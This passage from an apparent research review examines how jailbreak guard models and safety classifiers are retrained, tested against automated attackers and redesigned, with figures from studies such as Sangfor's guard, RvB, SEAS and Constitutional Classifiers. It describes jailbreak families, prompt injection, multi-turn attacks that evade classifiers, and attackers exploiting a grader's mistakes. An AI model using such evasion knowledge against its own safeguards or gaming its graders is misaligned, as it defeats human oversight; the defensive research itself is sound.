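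*Lattice* (2026) also uses a second classifier, a general-purpose guard model, to find possible misses in unlabelled traffic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) instead flags prompts unlike its training data. It detected 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks in its tests, but Ming and colleagues warn that harmful content resembling ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

Changes in a classifier's scores across many prompts can provide another signal. Leong tracked the overall score distribution and detected about 87% of simulated changes in traffic. But the false alarm rate rose more than fivefold on more varied traffic unless the monitor was recalibrated, and a change in scores doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is missing more.

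*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a language model's internal activations to compare a stream of attack prompts with each known source of attacks. It raises an alarm only after three consecutive checks in which no single known source explains the last ten prompts. It detected 46% of unseen sources, and a version that used the stream's whole history detected 65%. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. Adding either version to two existing filters increased detection of originally successful attacks by 7 to 10 percentage points. The ten-prompt version needs about a dozen prompts from a new source before its decision stops depending on older prompts, so it offers little protection when a single answer can cause harm.

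## A commercial guard model through six rounds of retraining

Sangfor retrains its guard model on failures from live customer traffic, whereas the weekly jailbreak detector worked on a partly simulated timeline. Ming and colleagues follow the model from v0, which Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026, to v6, which came out of the sixth round of retraining. They tested all seven versions on the six threats that set off the rounds, including threats a version had not yet been retrained to catch. The results show how well each repair worked, how long it lasted and whether it helped with the other threats.

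### From a confirmed failure to a new version

A round of retraining begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the deployed version has let through a new kind of threat. They learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. They learn of harmful topics missing from the training data mostly from customers, such as a bank that finds the model allowing requests for help with gambling.

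The system also looks for unfamiliar topics itself. It turns each conversation into a numerical representation of its meaning and calculates

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 closest training examples

where cosine similarity is 1 if two representations point in the same direction. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data, groups similar ones together, and sends any group of at least 30 to staff. A threat that appears only a few times won't reach them this way.

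Staff then write a description of the threat and supply at least 30 examples. The rest of the round is automatic:

1. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless, usually in both Chinese and English.
2. The system checks each label against criteria taken from the staff's description and sends faulty examples back for repair.
3. The deployed guard model labels each example eight times. The system keeps all the "hard" examples, which the model got wrong at least once or labelled with an average confidence of 80% or less, along with some of the easy ones.
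4. The system trains a new guard model, starting from the original base model, on everything kept in this and earlier rounds.
5. The system tests the new model and decides what to do with it.

The harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. For a jailbreak technique, the language models rewrite both harmful and harmless requests in the same style. For a new topic, the harmless examples are all about that topic. For instance, the gambling round included a harmless question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money.

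The decision in step 5 depends on F1 scores:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data, or hand over to staff after a second failure |
| Anything else | Corrective training, then test again |

The corrective training uses reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data. It rewards correct labels, penalises misses more than false alarms, and gives most weight to examples the model still gets wrong.

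If a model raises no false alarms, a five-point fall in F1 score from 99 to 94 means that the share of harmful items it misses rises from about 2% to about 11%. The rule also compares each version only with the one before, so the score on a threat could fall a few points in every round without blocking deployment. The rule doesn't cover threats that have not yet had a round.

A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with corrective training, and needs about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

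### Seven versions against six threats

Three of the threats are jailbreak techniques, which disguise a harmful request by rewriting it in classical Chinese, placing it in a role-play or expressing it in mathematical notation. The other three are topics, namely false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. One of the territorial examples is a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing is in South Korea. Sangfor's categories of harm follow the content rules where it operates, so other companies' models may score badly on territorial claims because those companies never tried to block them.

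The table gives F1 scores, with the score from each threat's own round in bold.

| Threat | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | **96.7** | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | **99.0** | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 71.3 | 70.0 | **99.2** | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 60.0 | **98.6** | 99.0 | 98.2 |
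| Role-play | 84.1 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.1 | 87.3 | **98.4** | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 | **97.0** |

The round of retraining that targeted each threat fixed the model's weakness to it, bringing scores to between 96.7 and 99.2. In later rounds, the score on each threat never fell more than 1.4 points below the score reached in that threat's own round.

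But each round of retraining did little for threats it hadn't yet covered. For the five threats after the first, F1 rose by an average of 6.7 points across all earlier rounds combined, and by 36.3 points in the round that targeted the threat. Training on one threat did little even for others that seemed related. Training on territorial misinformation barely changed the score for dangerous safety advice, and training on classical Chinese did not improve the score for mathematical notation, although classical Chinese and mathematical notation are both ways of disguising a request.

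Role-play's starting score of 84.1 is less of an exception than it looks, because about two-thirds of the items in its test set are harmful and a model that flagged every item would score 79.7. The v0 model flagged 67% of the harmless role-play prompts, so it mostly needed to learn which prompts to let through.

The contrast between 6.7 and 36.3 points probably understates transfer. If retraining on one threat had also fixed another, the second would not have prompted its own round of retraining and would not be in the table. The test sets also draw on errors the model made in production, which lowers the score of the version just before each repair. These biases don't explain why scores stayed so low through several rounds, but they make the table a poor guide to how often a repair prevents a future failure.

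Ming and colleagues repeated the six rounds with three other base models. Before the first round, the largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 20.3 on territorial claims and 47.5 on gambling. These scores were about the same as or lower than those of Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter model. After the sixth round, all three models scored above 95 on every threat.

### Published attacks from the same families

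Ming and colleagues conclude that a round of retraining teaches the model the form or category of a threat, not just the surface features of Sangfor's traffic. As evidence, they tested the final version on a set of published attacks for each of the three jailbreak techniques, and they had used none of these attacks in training. It scored 94.0 on the classical Chinese attacks, 97.1 on role-play and 92.4 on mathematical logic.

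These sets contain no harmless items, so a model can't raise a false alarm on them. Precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

This makes the scores look better than the recall behind them, which the table gives for selected versions.

| Published attacks caught | v0 | Just before own round | After own round | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (500) | 60% | 60% | 89% | 89% |
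| Role-play (529) | 70% | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| Mathematical logic (500) | 56% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

Recall rose sharply in each family's own round, so the model had learned more than the quirks of Sangfor's examples. But it still misses 14% of one published attack, so it does not fully cover that family. The published attacks may also not be fully independent of Sangfor's examples, since its staff draw on research papers when describing new techniques.

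The result supports generalisation within an attack family, as Peng and colleagues found for variants of known jailbreaks, but it is not evidence of transfer to new families. The same table gives a rough measure of such transfer. Four rounds of retraining on other threats raised recall on the role-play attacks by ten percentage points, and five rounds raised recall on the mathematical attacks by seven.

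### Keeping old repairs in place

The repairs probably lasted largely because of how Sangfor retrains the model. Examples from round one are still in the training data in round six, and each new model starts from the base model, so a bad version that Sangfor discards doesn't affect later ones.

An alternative that takes less compute is to keep training the current version on new data alone. *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates* (Sanders and Harang, 2023), which the security company Sophos supported, compared the two approaches on a malware detector. Sanders and Harang trained the detector on five months of data, about four million samples a month, then updated it on each of the next four months in turn. It did worse on the older months than a detector trained on all nine months at once.

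Penalising any change to the model's parameters reduced forgetting but also reduced learning. Mixing old samples into each update worked much better. The best version used equal amounts of old and new data and added a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for the old samples. It nearly matched full retraining, but each update took about twice as long as one on new data alone.

Full retraining is practical for Sangfor because its model and dataset are small. The original training data had about 200,000 records, each round adds between 2,000 and 2,800, and training takes about six hours on eight processors. Storing everything may be harder for a large platform. Senarath and Purohit (2025) point out in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* that keeping and retraining on a full dataset of user posts is expensive and can conflict with privacy.

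Another way to limit forgetting is to change only part of the model. *AdaptiveGuard*, which describes a guard model that updates itself on unusual prompts, compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With either method, the model learned to block nearly all of the new attacks. On ordinary prompts, the median F1 score was 85 after LoRA updates and 80 after ordinary fine-tuning.

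LoRA is no protection if the new data are too narrow. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, used it to train guard models on a small collection of jailbreaks and harmless counterparts, leaving out one of six attack methods at a time. One model, based on Qwen3-8B, let through only 0.9% of attacks from the omitted method, but it also refused 17.5% to 20.4% of the harmless counterparts. On two outside sets of harmless prompts, it refused 52.5% and 94.1%, up from 16.0% and 56.9% before the training. Its F1 score was almost the same whichever method was left out, and the researchers concluded that it had become stricter in general rather than learning to recognise the attacks.

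Sangfor's model shows no such shift. Its average F1 score across six public safety benchmarks rose by about 1.5 points between v0 and v6. On XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the score rose from 79.7 to 82.7.

Ming and colleagues did not train a version of their system that continued from the previous model, so they have not isolated the effect of retraining on all past data. Their test also ran for only six rounds, whereas old mistakes return after 40 rounds in Shirali and colleagues' worst case.

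### Training only on what the model got wrong

Retraining can create new misses, as Ming and colleagues found when they compared several ways of selecting training examples for role-play and gambling. The v0 model had flagged most harmless role-play prompts but let through most harmful gambling requests.

| Examples used | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless flagged | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless flagged |
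|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | 97.4% | 66.9% | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard examples only | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard, plus easy ones mainly from the label it handled worse | 95.3% | 1.4% | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| Hard, plus easy ones mainly from the label it handled better | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.9% | 1.5% |

Training on hard examples alone cut recall on role-play from 97.4% to 89.4%. In the test set of 1,260 harmful prompts, misses rose from 33 to 134, so the new model missed at least 101 prompts that v0 had caught. False alarms fell much further, from 430 to 20 of the 643 harmless prompts, and the model made far fewer errors overall. Much of v0's high recall had come from flagging almost anything written as role-play. (The paper gives this model an F1 score of 89.4, which repeats its recall. The counts imply about 93.6.)

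v0 wrongly flagged so many harmless role-play prompts that they made up most of the hard examples. The sizes of the different selections imply that about 1,100 of the 1,674 hard examples were harmless. A model trained only on the hard examples mostly learns to let role-play through, which explains the new misses.

To remedy this, Sangfor adds easy examples, mainly with the label the model already handles well (last row). It adds one easy example for every two hard ones with that label, and one for every four with the other label. This brought recall on role-play back to 97.7% while keeping false alarms low, so the displacement was avoidable.

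Selecting examples by the model's errors reduced the amount of training data needed but hardly improved accuracy. On role-play, training on the mixture of 2,235 examples worked about as well as training on the full 4,000. On gambling, the model trained on the mixture made 10 errors on 756 test items, compared with 19 for the model trained on the full set, a small difference for a single comparison. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering, where adding only successful attacks caused harm that adding a random selection of attacks did not.

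### Losses outside the trained threats

The corrective training in round five is another sign of displacement. The first stage of that round left role-play at 93.5, below the deployment threshold, and had cost each earlier threat between 1.5 and 2 points. Corrective training raised all five:

| Threat | Before corrective training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 93.8 | 96.4 |
| Territorial claims | 97.6 | 99.0 |
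| Dangerous safety advice | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Role-play | 93.5 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation (not yet trained) | 73.2 | 68.7 |

Training on role-play raised the model's F1 score on the only threat missing from its training data from 66.6 to 73.2, but the corrective stage then removed about two-thirds of that gain. Comparing only the deployed versions hides this loss, because the score still rose two points from v4 to v5. The fall may have come from false alarms, since the corrective stage penalises misses more heavily and F1 doesn't separate misses from false alarms. In round one, the only other round with a corrective stage, that stage instead raised the score for dangerous safety advice, which was not yet in the training data, by two points.

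The published attack sets give clearer evidence about misses because they contain only harmful items. After round one, the model caught 321 of the 500 attacks based on mathematical logic. After round two, which covered territorial claims, it caught 274 of the same 500, so it missed at least 47 that it had caught before.

Similarly, in the classical Chinese family, which Sangfor had already repaired, misses on the published attacks rose from 26 with v3 to 65 with v5, while the F1 score on Sangfor's own test went up slightly. A repair can therefore look stable on the developer's test set and weaken on attacks from another source.

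Chance may account for some of these changes, because each version is a new training run from the base model.

### Two threats that an anomaly detector ignored

Ming and colleagues also tested *AdaptiveGuard* on the six threats. The system measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from the averages for safe and unsafe prompts in its training data, adjusting for how widely the training prompts vary. It trains on the prompt only if both distances exceed a threshold.

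| Threat | Final F1, AdaptiveGuard | Final F1, Sangfor v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Territorial claims | 18.8 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.1 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 92.5 | 97.0 |

The system never learned about territorial claims or dangerous safety advice because its detector did not respond to them. Turning on an extractor fan during a gas leak can ignite the gas, but a confident instruction to do so reads like any other household tip. On the other four threats, the detector marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. Ming and colleagues still trained the system on every example of those four to give it a better chance.

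The detector did well in its own paper against ten attack methods that all change a request's form, for instance by encoding it or placing it inside code. The tests relied on the assumption that a new threat would look odd. The model was also updated only on harmful prompts and not tested on harmless prompts in the same style, so a model that had only learned to block the style would have passed.

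The comparison with Sangfor is uneven because Sangfor's system received a description of each threat and examples from staff who had already recognised it, while the rival had to notice the threat by itself. The test shows that the rival failed to discover two of the threats, but not how well it would have learned them from the same examples. Active monitoring judges a prompt by the chatbot's answers, so it does not depend on the prompt having unusual wording.

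### Results and limits in production

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor dealt with 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues chose six of them as representative for their tests. The system closed 14 of the 15 without staff taking over. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that generate examples were weak in that language, and the system passed the problem to staff after two failed attempts. Retraining on generated examples therefore depends on another model being able to write convincing versions of the threat.

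"Closed" means only that the new version passed the deployment rule, so attackers may still have been getting through. None of the scores comes from a random audit of customer traffic, so the study can't show how far the overall miss rate fell. Ming and colleagues also didn't give attackers a chance to adapt to each new version, although Sangfor's staff would presumably hear about successful new techniques later.

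The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, which make up nearly all of Sangfor's traffic. It doesn't cover attacks that develop over a longer conversation, the same gap that attackers found in Dinan and colleagues' classifier.

Sangfor deliberately has a person confirm threats at the start of each round. This delays the repair, but it makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the training data by planting examples in customer traffic. It also makes the system's coverage depend on what customers report and what staff recognise as a threat.

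Sangfor has a commercial interest in the results. Two of the paper's eight authors work for the company, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. Most of the test data come from the company's own traffic and staff. The researchers have released all nine test sets, so outsiders can check the labels and test other guard models on the same threats.

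## Automated attackers and guard models trained in turn

Sangfor's system still needs a person to recognise each new threat, a step that several research groups have removed. In their systems, one program attacks the current guard model, another uses the successful attacks to update it, and the cycle repeats. A third model usually judges which attacks worked. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early version, cut unsafe answers to hostile prompts by up to 84.7% in four rounds, but it retrained the chatbot itself rather than a separate classifier.

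### Four rounds of attacks and new rules

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) ran the loop on a separate guard, GPT-4o-mini, which checked each prompt against a list of safety rules and decided whether to block it. The guard protected a small chatbot chosen for its weak built-in safeguards. The attacking program took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and had up to 30 attempts to get each one past the guard. Another program looked for patterns in the successful attacks and added general rules against them to the guard's list. No model's weights changed, and the attacking program started afresh each round.

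Over four rounds, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded fell from 100% to 55%, and the average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1. The guard had clearly become harder to beat, but the attacker used the same general method in every round, so the guard may partly have learned patterns specific to that attacker.

Huang and colleagues also replayed old attacks. Newer guards blocked more of the successful attacks from every earlier round, so the repairs lasted, as they should when the guard keeps all its old rules. But the measure covers only guards from the same round as the attack or later, so it can't show whether the blind spot moved.

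The first and final guards were also tested on samples of 100 prompts from four outside benchmarks. The final guard did better on all four, but there was little room for improvement. On JailbreakBench, the share blocked rose from 96% to 99%. The first guard blocked nearly all of these prompts but none of the attacking program's requests, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a guard can resist an attacker who can keep trying.

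The false positive rate stayed near 0% throughout. However, a language model wrote the harmless test prompts, three for each harmful one, and the loop checked each new set of rules against those same prompts, so the rate on real users' requests could be higher.

### Attackers that repeat one style

Training rewards an automated attacker for every success, which pushes it towards whatever works most reliably. The guard may then train on thousands of versions of one attack and learn only how to block that attack.

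*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared an attacker trained against a chatbot that never changed with one trained by self-play, in which a single model alternated between attacking and defending and learned from both roles. GPT-4o then sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker facing the fixed chatbot used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 30%. The self-play attacks were still only about as varied as attacks spread evenly over 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker.

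Training an attacker and a defender against each other may not be enough to produce varied attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained mainly for prompt injection, in which planted text steers an AI system. In early self-play runs with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders with different strengths gave it a stronger incentive to find each one's particular weaknesses. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

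Both studies retrained the protected model. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a separate jailbreak guard, using four attackers and four guards. Every 50 rounds, they replaced the weakest model on a side with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two, and the selection favoured variety. They then tested the best single guard on 1,725 prompts, using a judge not used in training.

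| Guard | Attack success rate | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Trained on fixed data | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one guard | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four attackers and four guards | 4.6% | 3.8% |

A single pair of attacker and guard did only slightly better than training on fixed data, while the larger group halved the attack success rate. Part of that gain came from a better way of crediting each model during training. Without it, the larger group's attack success rate was 5.9%. The three trained guards' refusal rates differ by less than one prompt on the 250-prompt set, so the improvement probably didn't come from blocking more prompts overall.

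### Old weaknesses that return

An attacker and a guard can also get stuck in a cycle. Suppose the guard learns to block attack family A, so the attacker switches to B. The guard then trains on B and gets worse at blocking A, so the attacker returns to A. Each round looks like a successful repair, but neither makes lasting progress.

Testing every attacker against every defender can reveal such a cycle. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *SEAS* on a chatbot and an attacking model that they updated together three times. The table gives attack success rates.

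| | Original chatbot | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Along each row, attacks succeed less often after almost every update to the chatbot, so there is little sign of old weaknesses returning. In the last column, the final chatbot resisted 97% of the original attacker's prompts but failed against 74% of the newest attacker's. The attack success rate on the researchers' fixed test set had fallen from 62.2% to 7.0%, so a team relying on that test set would have thought the problem nearly solved.

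One way to prevent cycles is to keep training the guard against old attackers. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this with a guard that checks an AI agent's proposed actions and learns written rules from its failures. They chose a mix of old and new attackers that exposed the guard's current weaknesses, rather than always using the latest attacker. No version of the attacker was the strongest against every version of the guard, a situation where cycles can arise.

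They then tested both guards with an attacker based on a different language model from the one used in training. Attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time against the guard trained on the mix of old and new attackers, 36.2% against the guard trained only on the latest attacker, and 95.0% with no guard. This supports keeping old attackers in training, although each figure comes from a single training run.

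In the same experiment, an untrained guard with basic instructions and a fixed refusal message had an attack success rate of 30.3%, so four rounds of updates had not made the system any harder to attack. The updates did make it more useful, because the trained guard explained its refusals, which helped agents complete 68.4% of legitimate tasks under attack, up from 58.6%. Attackers could also read these explanations, and when an untrained guard wrote them, the attack success rate rose to 39.3%.

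### Scores that rise because the attacker has stalled

Pahwa and colleagues warn that a guard's training reward also keeps rising when the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, so a rising reward isn't enough to tell whether the guard has improved or the attacker is weak. A steady reward is ambiguous too, since both sides may be improving, or neither may be.

Testing each side against a fixed opponent helps to separate these cases. In *Peer Pressure*, which mostly concerns code security, attackers hide flaws in software and guards review the code. Both sides improved during training, as the attackers' success against the original guards rose from 19% to 37% and the guards' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. The attackers' success against the current guards showed no clear trend and averaged 14%, so that measure alone would not have shown the improvement.

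For the jailbreak guard, the researchers used WildGuard, an existing guard model, as the outside opponent. The attackers' success rate against WildGuard rose from 12.4% to 27.8%, which shows that they had kept improving. The new guard let through 9.3% of the same prompts.

### Attacks from outside the loop

An attacker that keeps improving may still miss whole families of attack. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by leaving some families out of a guard's training. The attacking program kept a list of strategies and added to it by collecting new ones from public sources and by altering and combining old ones. The guard trained on the resulting attacks, and the attacker then adapted to the updated guard.

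As the list grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of the omitted families fell from 54% to 26%. When the list stayed at 50, the final rate was 49%. When the list grew without feedback from the current guard, the final rate was 38%. The growing list and the feedback each accounted for about half of the difference between 49% and 26%.

This is better evidence of transfer than most earlier experiments on guard models provide. However, the omitted attack families may have resembled the others, and about a quarter of the attacks from the omitted families still succeeded.

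Qi and colleagues also compared the loop with training on a fixed set of the same size, produced by the final attacker. Across nine public benchmarks, the guard from the loop caught 95.0% of harmful prompts, while the guard trained on the fixed set caught 89.6%. This suggests that aiming attacks at each successive guard helped, beyond the benefit of having a strong attacker.

The harmless training examples also mattered. Like Sangfor, Qi and colleagues disguised harmless prompts in the same ways as harmful ones. Their guard let through 80% of one difficult set of harmless prompts. A guard trained without the disguised harmless examples let through 59%, and one trained without any harmless examples let through 25%. Both of these guards caught a larger share of harmful prompts, perhaps only because they were stricter in general.

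Liu and colleagues tried three outside attacking programs on chatbots of three sizes. Self-play training reduced attack success by an average of 31%. For the largest chatbot, one program's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but a program that attacks over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. These tests compared the retrained chatbots only with the originals, so they don't show how much of the gain required an evolving attacker. Fixed benchmarks give some indication. On the hardest one, attack success was 74.2% for the original chatbot, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play.

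### Human and automated attackers

Automated attackers can now outperform people on a given task. Wallace and colleagues tested automated attackers on scenarios from a public competition in which people had tried to hijack AI agents. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human success rate when it wrote a single attack without testing it. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, succeeded in far more scenarios.

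An automated attacker can succeed more often without using a wider range of attacks. The researchers gave the program the scenario and the attacker's goal, and they note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack it would not consider. But people can also be repetitive. Redwood's contractors relied on a handful of strategies.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset. However, people had written those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

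Automated red-teaming can be very cheap. Huang and colleagues' cost estimates for all four rounds of their guardrail experiment add up to about $11. Redwood's contractors cost about $8 for each failure they found. The cost per round in Huang's experiment rose from $1.00 to $4.31 as successful attacks became harder to find. According to Ge and colleagues, human red-teaming of a large language model can take dozens to hundreds of annotators. But the strongest automated attackers take a lot of computation to train. GPT-Red took roughly as much as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

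Unreliable labels are a greater weakness. Most of these loops rely on a model to judge whether an attack succeeded, so they inherit its blind spots. The attacker may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, a chatbot had instructions not to use certain symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this.

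Testing with a second judge gives some protection against overfitting to the first. Liu and colleagues trained a chatbot with one guard model as the judge and evaluated it with another, and the safety gains remained.

In code security, a program can check the label by running the code. For 600 code changes, Pahwa and colleagues compared this check with judgments made only by reading the code. Those judgments wrongly flagged 18.3% of the changes that no attack could exploit and missed 4.6% of those that an attack did exploit. Whether a prompt is harmful is usually a matter of judgment and can't be tested this way, so a loop that trains a safety classifier still needs people to check at least a sample of its labels.

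## Changing the classifier's inputs or its written policy instead of adding examples

Most of the loops described so far respond to a miss by adding training examples. More examples can't fix a miss if the classifier never receives the information that makes the item harmful, or if the policy behind the labels is wrong. Developers then have to change the classifier's inputs or rewrite the policy.

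### Misses caused by missing information

Suppose a filter checks a cooking assistant's answers but doesn't see the questions. The answer "Yes, you can eat them raw" is fine if the user asked about carrots and harmful if the user asked about kidney beans, which are poisonous raw. The filter receives the same words in both cases, so it has to give both answers the same label.

If 90 of every 100 such answers are about carrots and 10 are about kidney beans, a filter that passes them misses all 10 harmful ones, and a filter that blocks them raises 90 false alarms. For items that look identical to the classifier, the lowest possible error rate is

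minimum error = min(h, 1 − h)

where h is the share of those items that are harmful, here 10%. Retraining can't get below this. If the developers add 100 copies of the missed answer to the original 100 examples, 110 of the 200 are now labelled harmful, and the filter starts to block the answer every time. The 10 misses disappear and 90 false alarms replace them. A filter that also reads the question can get all 100 right.

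To a filter that sees only answers, these items look randomly labelled, so Shirali and colleagues' result on random labels applies, and the items will make up a far larger share of the retraining data than of the traffic. Inoculation by fine-tuning would expose the problem with only a hundred examples, because training on them would either leave the misses in place or cause false alarms.

### Training from a written policy

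Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers had this weakness in one of their two parts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments, training a chatbot on successful red-team attacks did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. To build the classifiers, the researchers instead started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with producing restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers varied them by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques.

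An input classifier read the user's request. An output classifier read the chatbot's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway, but it did not see the request. The researchers partly made up for this by training the input classifier to block requests that would make the answer unreadable without the request. This works only when the input classifier recognises such a request.

About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed because a software error let some further text reach the user, although the classifier had correctly flagged the answers. More training examples would not have fixed that error.

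The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved method reduced this to 1.74% under the same policy. A version covering only chemical weapons cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

Much of the improvement came from describing harmless content better. Adding examples written from the list of permitted content improved resistance to attack by over 40%, because the classifier could then block more attacks without exceeding the limit on false alarms. The researchers left automatically generated attacks out of the training data for the chemical weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

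### Reading the answer together with the question

Later testing found two kinds of attack that got past the first design. One spread a request across harmless-looking text, and the other disguised the answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the request. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request first, then checks the answer in batches with the request still in view.

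They next reduced the computation required in two steps. First, they put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one, so that the larger one examined only the exchanges the smaller one flagged. Then they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activations.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk failure is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

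| System | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Smaller exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

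The change from the first row to the second is the best evidence for redesign. The researchers used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, with no special training, so new examples of the two attacks can't explain the lower failure rate. The exchange classifier's ability to read the request may not explain all of the improvement, because it is also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, which is why the cost rose by half. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers resist attacks better.

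The difference could also be due to chance. If both designs failed equally often, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. Pooled, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between them and the first design only about one time in 20. But the pooled figure combines the effects of several changes, because for the last two systems Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes.

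The savings in computation are easier to attribute to specific changes. The system with a smaller classifier in front of a larger one used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone, and updating the larger classifier alone gave a threefold reduction. The probe then cut computation by a further factor of about eight, because it reuses calculations the chatbot has already done and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% in computation.

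Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% for the first published system to 0.05%. Most of that fall did not come from the redesign, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design already had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third. They rose slightly when the probe replaced the smaller classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their data and found that adding more did not help. Combining the probe with a text classifier helped, because their errors were less similar than those of two text classifiers. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts had never entered the training data. In the earlier study, text classifiers kept improving with more synthetic data, so the limit on adding examples may be specific to the probe.

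None of these comparisons shows how much retraining alone could have improved the old design. Measuring that would require training the old design on the newly found attacks and testing it with new red-teamers. Experts outside the bounty programme defeated the two-stage version without the probe, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports further failures of the deployed exchange classifier.

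### Rewriting the policy

A classifier can apply its policy accurately and still block the wrong things. Fable 5's first biology classifier was deliberately very broad. To narrow it, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to add detailed exemptions for benign uses, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, then generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. This update cut biology diversions by about 85%. Because the new policy changed which requests should be blocked, that figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier got at applying a fixed policy, nor does it measure misses.

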